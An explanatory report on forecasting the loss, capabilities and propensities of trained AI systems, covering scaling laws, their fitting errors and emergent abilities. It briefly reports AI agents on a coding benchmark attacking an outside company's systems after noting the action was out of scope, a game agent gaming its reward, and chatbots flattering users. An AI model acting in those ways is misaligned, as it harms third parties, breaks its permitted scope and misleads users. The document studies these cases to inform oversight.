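# Predicting and controlling AI systems that are trained rather than designed

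## What it means to grow an AI system, and what its operator must predict

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude get their abilities from training. Engineers write a program that adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on examples and exercises, but no one writes or fully understands the procedures those numbers encode. In ordinary software, a programmer has specified each thing the program does. This difference matters most to an AI system's operator, the organisation that trains or runs it and is responsible for controlling it. Control means being able to keep the system's actions within chosen bounds and to correct or stop it. The operator makes many decisions about control before the next system exists, such as which safeguards to build, whom to give access, and whether to train the system at all. It therefore needs to predict what that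 system will be able to do and how it will behave.

### How engineers make a language model

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are numbers that determine how it weights and combines signals to compute these probabilities. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. A model's parameters start at random values, so its output is gibberish at first.

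In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. The training program feeds it passages from an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and checks the model's probabilities against the token that really comes next. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose the passage runs "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. Averaging over N tokens gives the loss:

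L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

This average is also called log-perplexity. It is the training loss when computed on the text used for training, and the test loss, or held-out loss, when computed on text that the engineers kept out of training. The test loss measures how well the model predicts passages it has not seen.

Gradient descent is the method that brings the loss down. For each parameter w, the program calculates how the loss would change if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

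w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the step size. The program updates all the parameters at once and repeats this over trillions of tokens, and nobody needs to know what any given parameter is for. Any internal arrangement that improves prediction tends to stay. Because the training text contains worked sums, computer programs and detective stories, some of these arrangements do arithmetic, write code and keep track of where characters were.

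After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers usually train it first on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model (a second network that imitates human ratings) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

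A programmer who writes code to add three-digit numbers tells the computer to add the units, carry if the result exceeds nine, and move left. Anyone who reads that rule can prove, before running it, that it works for every pair of numbers. OpenAI's engineers gave GPT-3 no such rule, but it learned to add from training on text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time in OpenAI's own tests. The engineers found this out by giving the model sums to solve, and a reader of their code could not work out which answers would be wrong.

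### Grown, built or bred

AI systems made this way are usually described as "grown". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, credits the word to a co-founder, Chris Olah, who likes to say that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares the process to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. AI developers choose the architecture (the layout of the network, usually a variant of the Transformer), the broad type of data and the training algorithm. The mechanisms inside the model emerge from those ingredients, and Amodei says developers understand these mechanisms poorly.

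Others in the field talk the same way. In his speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025), another Anthropic co-founder, called the technology "more akin to something grown than something made". He said the company grows a larger system, then runs tests to see what it has. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said in *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that AI developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than makers of traditional software are.

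Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also describe AI as grown, but draw a darker conclusion. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Its second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted" (listed in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*). *Why does gradient descent matter?*, another page of that online supplement, explains that experts can sincerely claim to understand AI because they read and improve the code that adjusts a model's numbers, even though the AI consists of those numbers and nobody understands what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that minds made in this way will have aims nobody intended, and they compare the developers' role to that of natural selection rather than an engineer's.

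The sharpest objection to that last comparison is that it leaves out how much developers choose. Natural selection has no plan, whereas an AI company decides what text goes into pretraining, designs the reward models and builds the exercises for reinforcement learning. The forum essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dog breeding as a closer parallel, since breeders picked the traits they wanted and got animals that mostly live safely with people. It adds that gradient descent is more precise than breeding, because it adjusts every parameter on every example, while breeders wait generations for a useful mutation. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper, likewise describes AI development as domestication, in which people with foresight select for traits such as docility.

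The objection is right about natural selection, and it corrects a loose use of "grown" that makes developers sound like bystanders. It is weaker evidence that developers understand what they have made, because breeders also choose without designing. *AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, 2026) groups AI with technologies that people have shaped over time, and contrasts these with a car, whose engineer could explain every part. Clark recalls that in 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game, and the engineers chose to reward it for its score. The boat went to the middle of the course and drove through the same high-scoring barrel over and over, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. The engineers had complete control over the reward but still had to watch the boat to learn what behavior they had rewarded.

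Both camps cite chatbots' tendency to flatter users, sometimes to the point of feeding delusions. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as a sign that training picks up whatever tendency is easiest to reinforce, and they point out that the data fit "be helpful" and "get the human to say you were helpful" equally well. The essay on selective breeding blames the training objective, because developers also trained models to be enjoyable to talk to, which implies that a better objective would help. Either way, an operator cannot tell from the plan how the system will turn out, and the essay ends by recommending experiments over analogies. Breeding does suggest that some prediction is possible without a blueprint, since someone who knows nothing of canine genetics can still expect the puppies of two sheepdogs to chase sheep.

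### Four targets of prediction

An operator planning a new system might want to forecast its loss, its capability (what it can do when it tries), its propensity (what it tends to do, given what it can do), or when systems will reach some level of ability. Being able to forecast one of these does not mean the operator can forecast the others.

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast, but on its own it is the least informative about danger. Researchers have found that it falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and computation grow together, and they call the fitted formula a scaling law. An operator can use a scaling law to estimate how much a larger training run will reduce loss, and to notice when a run goes wrong. It is also the only link between the decisions an operator can make today and the general quality of a future model.

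Ganguli and colleagues, then at Anthropic, made an early argument that this link falls short because large models combine predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding, versions of DeepMind's Gopher model below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In a set of Google models that write programs, the success rate rose from 6% to 13% when the parameter count doubled, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase.

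A smooth loss curve can hide such jumps because the loss averages over all kinds of text, and any one task is a tiny part of the total. If one token in 100,000 were the answer to a sum, and the model's loss on those tokens fell from 5 to zero, the overall loss would fall by 0.00005, which is too little to see on the curve. The examples somewhat overstate how sudden the jumps are, because the largest GPT-3 model is more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, and a sum with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. Even so, an operator who had only those few models to go on would have been surprised.

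The paper also argues that this combination shapes the industry. Predictable loss makes a large investment less risky, so companies keep building bigger models, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee the effects of releasing those models.

A system's capability limits the harm it could do, whether on its own or in the hands of a malicious user, and so determines how strong the safeguards must be. But capability alone isn't enough to predict what the system will do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. It may be able to find the best allocation and still consistently produce a worse one because it favours one sex or age group.

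The same paper gives the distinction a mathematical form. More of a capability never hurts, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability θ and falls with difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The constant a sets how steep the rise is. A propensity can do damage in either direction. Offered a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500, a reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the $10, while the middle option has the highest expected value. The authors therefore multiply two curves, one for too little of the tendency and one for too much:

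P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the acceptable range, and A scales the peak to 1. If u goes to infinity, so that no amount is too much, the formula reduces to the one for capability. The team used prompts to push models from six families towards one end or the other of four tendencies, including risk aversion and willingness to answer questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone.

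Measurement of this kind is still coarse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 tendencies, using test questions that one AI model wrote and another rated. On a seven-level scale, the rater's band exactly matched the one the question-writer had aimed at for 30.5% of the questions, and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. In the earlier experiments, the researchers had also induced the tendencies themselves, whereas an operator has to worry about tendencies that training has produced without anyone noticing.

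VandeHei and Allen report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was "outside intended scope" and that other agents were doing it, and concluded that they should carry on. The attack depended on both ability and propensity. A test of hacking skill could have shown that the agents were able to break in, but not whether they would do so to finish an assignment.

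OpenAI responded by slowing its most advanced training while it put stronger security in place. Safeguards take time to build, so a correct forecast of what systems will eventually do is of little use to an operator who expects it to happen five years too late. In his 2025 essay, Amodei bet that researchers would have reliable tools for diagnosing problems inside a model within five to ten years. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, possibly years before those tools.

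### Bounds instead of exact predictions

An operator can usually control a language model without forecasting every output exactly. To decide whether to release a model, for example, the operator needs good grounds for believing that its ability on a test of weapons knowledge is below the level that would help a malicious user, but doesn't need its precise score. Similarly, a propensity is acceptable at any value between l and u in the formula above, so the operator doesn't need to predict the exact value. Amodei notes that people understand, and sometimes control, economies and other complex systems at the level of principles without knowing the details. He also says that firms keep AI systems out of high-stakes work, where a few mistakes could be very harmful, partly because they cannot set limits on the systems' errors.

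A bound has to be tight enough for the system's intended use. Suppose an operator could show that at most one task in a million ends in a serious breach. At ten million tasks a day, that would still allow ten breaches a day. The operator can make up for a loose bound by restricting the system. For example, an agent with no network connection cannot attack another company's servers over the network, whatever its tendencies. But each restriction also reduces the work the system can do.

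The bound also has to be true, which is hard to establish for open-ended systems. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a game whose developers gave GPT-3 extra training for fantasy role-play. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. They had access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities, including any that nobody had thought to test, through a product that seemed to have one narrow purpose.

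## Forecasting training loss before a run

An operator can estimate the loss of a large training run by training much smaller models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it to the scale of the large run. This takes far less compute than the large run. The estimate's accuracy depends on how far the curve is extended and on whether the large run follows the same recipe as the small ones.

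### Loss and perplexity

The loss described above is a form of cross-entropy, which compares two sets of probabilities. If p_k is the true probability that token k comes next and q_k is the probability the model gives it, the cross-entropy is:

H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log q_k

In a real passage only one token comes next. Engineers set p to 1 for that token and 0 for all others, which leaves the penalty −log q. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty. Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8:

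- penalties: −log(1/2) = 0.69 and −log(1/8) = 2.08
- loss: (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39
- perplexity: e^1.39 = 4

On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. With base-2 logarithms, the penalties are 1 bit and 3 bits, so a compression program using the model's probabilities could store the two tokens in about 4 bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes pretraining as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and to use it in shared safety standards.

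Loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If a sentence about a coin toss ends in "heads" half the time and "tails" half the time, even a perfect model can only give each a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the last word is 0.69. This unavoidable loss is the entropy of the text.

A model can also have a low average loss and still give a wrong answer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proved this for a common class of Transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones. If such a model confidently copies ever longer strings of one pattern, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity (average loss per token) close to zero. In the paper's experiments, one string was all zeros and the other ended in a single 1. As the strings grew, the model's outputs for the two became almost identical,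 so it was likely to miss the final 1, but the high loss on that one token hardly changed the average.

### Fitting a curve to small runs

The forecasting procedure has six steps.

1. Engineers fix the recipe: the architecture, the mixture of training text, and the rules for choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the step size that they pick before training). A rule may give larger models a smaller step size, but the rule itself stays the same.
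2. They train a "ladder" of small models, varying the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D.
3. They measure the final loss of each model on the same text.
4. A program searches for the constants that bring a formula closest to the measured losses.
5. The engineers put the N and D of the planned run into the formula, and record the answer before the run finishes.
6. They compare the forecast with the finished run. A loss well above the curve may mean a fault in the code, the data or the settings.

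The most popular formula comes from a DeepMind team, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss the formula allows. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

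For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7×10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4×10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the two extra terms shrink to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss is about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so this second run would need a hundred times the computation to lower the loss by 0.12.

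Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the constants were wrong. They recovered the results of 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the same formula to them (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). The table applies three sets of constants to the two runs above.

| Constants | E | A | α | B | β | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Ten times both |
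| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Published, before rounding | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 1.92 | 1.81 |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The published and refitted constants give forecasts that differ by 0.03 for the smaller run and 0.08 for the larger one. For the larger run, the published constants forecast a loss of 1.81, which is below the refitted floor of 1.82. If the refit is right, no model trained with this recipe could reach 1.81, whatever its size.

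Rounding explains part of the error. The rest arose because the DeepMind team's fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made its search stop before it had found the best constants. One of the team's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault made the result look far too certain. The team reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to computation. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but the team probably had fewer than 500. The refit is also uncertain, since the colours in the chart gave each loss only to within about 0.01, but its standard error for the floor is 0.03, much less than the gap between the two floors.

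There was already a sign of a problem with the published constants. They implied that the best model would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the DeepMind team's two other methods gave about 20, as does the refit.

### From the first power laws to GPT-4

The modern work on forecasting loss began with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and computation, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. For a model with N parameters, the law was L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a constant, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. The formula lets loss approach zero as models grow, although the team wrote that the loss would have to flatten out before then.

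The early law led developers to use computation inefficiently. It implied that an operator with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built very large models, including GPT-3 and Gopher, and trained them on about 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Their published formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 parts of a standard collection.

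OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a much longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, in which C is training computation and c is the floor, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's run started, without using partial results from the run, and tested it on internal company code that was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. This is good evidence that a careful operator can forecast loss across a factor of 10,000 in computation. But OpenAI withheld the model's size and training computation and gave no figure for the error, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the success came from the method rather than from choices specific to OpenAI.

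*nanoLM* (2023) reports a forecast loss of 2.861 for a model with 52 billion parameters. The actual loss was 2.883, so the error was less than 1%. But the next-smaller model, with 3.4 billion parameters, already had a loss of 2.958, so the larger model reduced the loss by only 0.075. The forecast reduction was 0.097, almost 30% too high. Because most of the loss is irreducible, a small percentage error in the total can be a large percentage error in the improvement the operator is paying for.

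### How far small runs can be trusted

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 survey which found that many published scaling laws were hard to reproduce, and that those based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. They argue that the main cause is poor tuning. They fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves' forecasts on a model of 268 million. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but its forecast was poor, and with 256 the forecast was accurate.

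Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a good combination 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. The extra tries take relatively little compute, since a single run at 1 billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs at 4 million if data grows in proportion to model size.

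Tuning solves only part of the problem. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with fresh samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but differed farther from it, because each sample gave a very different estimate of the floor. Their successful forecast was for a model only eight times larger than the largest one on the ladder.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how wide this separation can be. They took four ladders from earlier papers, ran the standard fitting procedure on each, and then searched for other constants that matched the small runs at least as well. They then extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training computation. Within a single ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference came from imperfect searching,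 since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better searching would not remove all of it, because on artificial data two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed 75-fold.

These factors matter less to an operator whose budget is already fixed. The curve is nearly flat at large scale, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in computation. In the worked example above, a hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by only 0.12. An operator can therefore forecast the loss of a planned run much more precisely than the size of run that it or a competitor would need to reach a particular loss.

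Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits, and provide an algorithm that finds it. The algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any point in each box could have. If that error is higher than the error of a fit it has already found, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats. The resulting band is guaranteed to contain the forecast of every near-optimal fit, provided that the formula has the right form.

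*Skaling* (2026) compares the Hoffmann formula with an alternative that keeps the same exponents but combines the terms more as Kaplan's does. On a partial set of runs, the alternative's error for the most distant models was about a sixth of the Hoffmann formula's, while on the full set the two errors were almost equal. A variant of the alternative had smaller errors than the original within the range of the partial data, but nearly four times its error on the most distant models. So an operator cannot pick the best formula for a long extrapolation just by checking which one fits the small runs best.

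### How forecasts fail

A forecast can fail because the data changed between the small runs and the large one. Some text is easier to predict than other text. Chinchilla's loss per byte on computer code was about half its loss on web pages, so adding code to the mixture would lower the average loss even if the model were no better at predicting either. The operator can detect this by measuring the loss on each kind of text separately. Changing only the test text matters less. Kaplan and colleagues found that it shifted the loss by a roughly constant amount without changing the trend. Hoffmann's team also found that near-equal growth in parameters and tokens was best for both web text and code, so advice about model size applies to new data better than the loss values do. When the training data changes, the earlier relationship between a model's loss and its abilities also no longer holds.

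Poor tuning usually scatters points that should lie on a smooth curve. But if only the small models are badly tuned, their losses are too high, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast for the next model too optimistic. The disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann came partly from this kind of problem. Engineers normally reduce the step size during a run, and Kaplan's team used the same schedule of reductions for every model. A loss measured partway through such a run is worse than the loss of a model whose schedule was designed to end there. In Hoffmann's account, this made training on less text look less effective than it is, and contributed to Kaplan's advice to favour model size over data.

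The formula treats every token as new, so its forecasts are less reliable when data is repeated. Hoffmann's team expected its results to hold only if training made no more than one pass over the data. Suppose the larger run in the example makes ten passes over only 1.4 trillion different tokens. If the extra passes taught the model nothing, the third term would stay at 0.163 and the loss would be 1.89 instead of the forecast 1.81. The actual loss would probably lie between the two, unless the model began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting anything else. In that case the loss on the training text would keep falling while the loss on held-out text levelled off or rose.

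Forecasters find it harder to notice when they have mistaken the approach to a floor for a steady trend, because a curve with a floor can look like one without it over a limited range. A pure power law through the two published forecasts, 1.94 and 1.81, would give a loss of 1.70 after another hundredfold increase in computation and 1.59 after a further hundredfold increase, while the formula with a floor gives 1.75 and 1.72. The error becomes obvious only when larger runs repeatedly have higher losses than forecast.

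The choice of floor can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie's team compared Transformers that normalise their internal signals before each layer's calculation with others that do so afterwards. When the team fitted a separate floor to each design, normalising afterwards appeared to overtake normalising beforehand at sizes larger than those tested, but this did not happen when the two designs shared a floor.

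A perfect scaling law would give the loss for a run of a given size, but it would not predict when an operator will carry out that run or what better recipe the operator will have by then. The yearly pace at which loss falls can change sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did in 2022–2025.

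### What theory explains about power laws

Each of the three terms in the Hoffmann formula has a theoretical explanation. E is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur. The term in N is the gap between that predictor and the best possible model with N parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The term in D arises because training on a limited amount of text does not find that best model, and it shrinks as D grows. The sum of the three terms therefore falls more and more slowly towards E as N and D increase.

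The exponents and constants in these laws have to be measured, because theory does not supply them. For simple networks with two layers, mathematicians expect the gap due to size to shrink in proportion to 1/N^0.5. For gradient descent, they have shown that the gap due to data can shrink no faster than 1/D^0.5 in general. Hoffmann and colleagues measured exponents of 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, and the refit gives 0.35 and 0.37. Ten times as many parameters would divide the gap due to size by 3.2 if the exponent were 0.5, but only by 2.2 if it is 0.34. Kaplan's team also points out that the constants in its laws have no fundamental meaning, because they depend on how text is split into tokens.

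The theory also does not show how far a fitted curve can be extrapolated. When Hoffmann's team fitted separate lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of its results, the lines gave different projections for larger models. The formula assumes a straight power law, but the relation was slightly curved, and the team left that curvature for later work.

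## Estimating task performance from training loss

An operator cannot tell from a forecast loss of 1.81 whether a model will be able to prove a theorem or break into a server, so researchers also fit curves to benchmark scores. Some fit a curve directly from training computation to the score, some forecast the loss first and convert it into a score, and others look for patterns in the scores of many public models.

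### From computation straight to a score

OpenAI made an early forecast of this kind for GPT-4 on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems. A model passes a problem if the program it writes passes a set of tests. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate for models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then extended it to GPT-4. The forecast was accurate, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. On individual problems, a larger model sometimes did worse than a smaller one, even though the average improved smoothly.

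Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested the idea on twelve benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the accuracy, C is the training computation, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. Suppose a model gets 30% of a test right, and one trained with ten times the computation gets 50%. Then −log Q has fallen from 1.20 to 0.69, which is 0.576 times its earlier value. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 0.40, an accuracy of 67%, and one more should give 79%. On multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero. With four options, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 20%.

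The team fitted the curves to smaller runs and used them to forecast runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on school mathematics problems. A more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend once, had an average error of 2.5 points but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

These results came from favourable conditions. Every run used the same data mixture and 20 training tokens per parameter. A version of the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens allowed that ratio to vary, with an error of 1.8 points on held-out runs. The main fit also excluded runs that scored within 5 points of chance, because those scores were too noisy. A direct fit therefore suits an operator that is scaling up a recipe it already uses, on a task its small models can already partly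 do. It doesn't work if all the small models score near chance, because their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

### Through loss to a score

A two-step fit first forecasts loss, either on general text or on the correct answers to the benchmark's questions. It then converts that loss into an accuracy using a second curve, fitted to the small models. Meta forecast scores for Llama 3 this way, using an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) for the second step. Another common choice is y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the loss, y is the score, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

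Loss is useful for estimating task performance because models with the same loss tend to get the same score on a task, even if they differ in size and in the amount of text they were trained on. Lourie and colleagues cite experiments in which this held across different architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. The method therefore suits an operator choosing between plans that use the same data but differ in model size or length of training.

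The disadvantage of the two-step method is that an error in the predicted loss grows when the loss is converted to accuracy. For example, the two sets of constants for the Hoffmann formula gave losses of 1.81 and 1.89 for the same large run. On an invented task where accuracy is 1/(1 + e^((L − 1.9)/0.05)) and L is the loss, those losses would mean accuracies of 86% and 55%. Krajewski and colleagues found that their direct fits extrapolated better than two-step fits to the same runs, and attribute this to errors building up across the two steps.

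For many tasks, training loss does not reliably predict performance. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good fits between loss and performance. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

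The text used to measure the loss also matters. When loss was measured on web text, models trained on the RedPajama text collection seemed to do better on one question-answering task than models with the same loss trained on another collection, C4. The order reversed when loss was measured on computer code. Small changes to a test also affected how scores tracked loss. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in another, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways.

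These failures conflict with the direct fits less than they seem to. Krajewski's team chose twelve popular benchmarks, used one training recipe and excluded scores near chance, while the 46 tasks include many that small models can barely do. Some of the failures also come from too little data. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, showed no trend in one study because its models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a study with a wider range found a trend. An operator still cannot assume that a new task will be predictable, and has to check the curve on its own models first.

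### Across many public models

Outsiders who cannot train a series of models of increasing size for every question can test models that other people have trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised reasoning and programming, raised the total to about 97%.

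These three numbers, S, serve as a measure of a model's general ability. Within a family of models, S rises in proportion to the logarithm of training computation:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same computation. The link from S to a harder task is the same for all families:

score ≈ σ(β·S + α)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the capability formula in the opening section, and β and α are constants for the task. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, which require a series of actions. They also found that several abilities thought to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-curve, which they could fit with models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method needs only 10 to 20 well-chosen models.

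But the prediction for GPT-4 used GPT-4's own scores on the simpler benchmarks, so nobody could have made it before GPT-4 existed. For a model that hasn't been trained yet, an operator must first estimate S from computation, but θ and ν are unknown for a new recipe. The method works best for estimating how an existing model will do on a test that is expensive to run.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate how well a model of a given size can do after the best post-training currently in use. They gathered scores on six benchmarks from about 7,000 models released between 2022 and 2026, many of them post-trained in different ways from the same base model. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve that has 98% of models below it at every level of pretraining computation. To do this, the fitting program penalises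 the curve 49 times as heavily for each point a model scores above it as for each point a model scores below it.

At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining, the curve puts the upper limit at 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Curves fitted to one period's models also held for the next period's on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up because newer models scored higher with the same pretraining computation.

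The share was off by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computation. Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only within the range of computation they had already seen, so the result applies to later models of similar size, not larger ones. Within that range, the method gives an operator or regulator a rough upper estimate of the performance others could get from a base model.

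### The dispute over emergent abilities

All these methods need small models that show some sign of the ability. Wei and colleagues (2022) argued that small models show no sign of some abilities. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they called an ability emergent if models perform no better than random guessing up to some scale and well above it beyond that scale. They cited multi-step reasoning and translating after seeing a few examples.

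A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed most of these jumps to the scoring rule. Many of the benchmarks gave credit only if the whole answer was right. When they used measures that give partial credit, such as the number of wrong digits or the probability of the correct answer, the curves became mostly smooth.

For example, if a task has ten steps and any mistake spoils the result, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p¹⁰, assuming mistakes are independent.

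| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Loss per step (−log p) | Chance of completing the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress while accuracy per step rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and would then see the completion rate climb from 11% to 90%. Small test sets make the jump look even sharper. At 0.50 per step, a model completes about one task in a thousand, so it would usually score zero on a benchmark with 100 tasks.

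The same arithmetic may explain why forecasters work with the logarithm of the pass rate. The logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p. If the loss per step falls as a/C^α, then −log of the pass rate falls as 10a/C^α, which has the same form as Krajewski's formula. On that scale the pass rate does not jump, provided the operator runs enough trials to measure very low rates.

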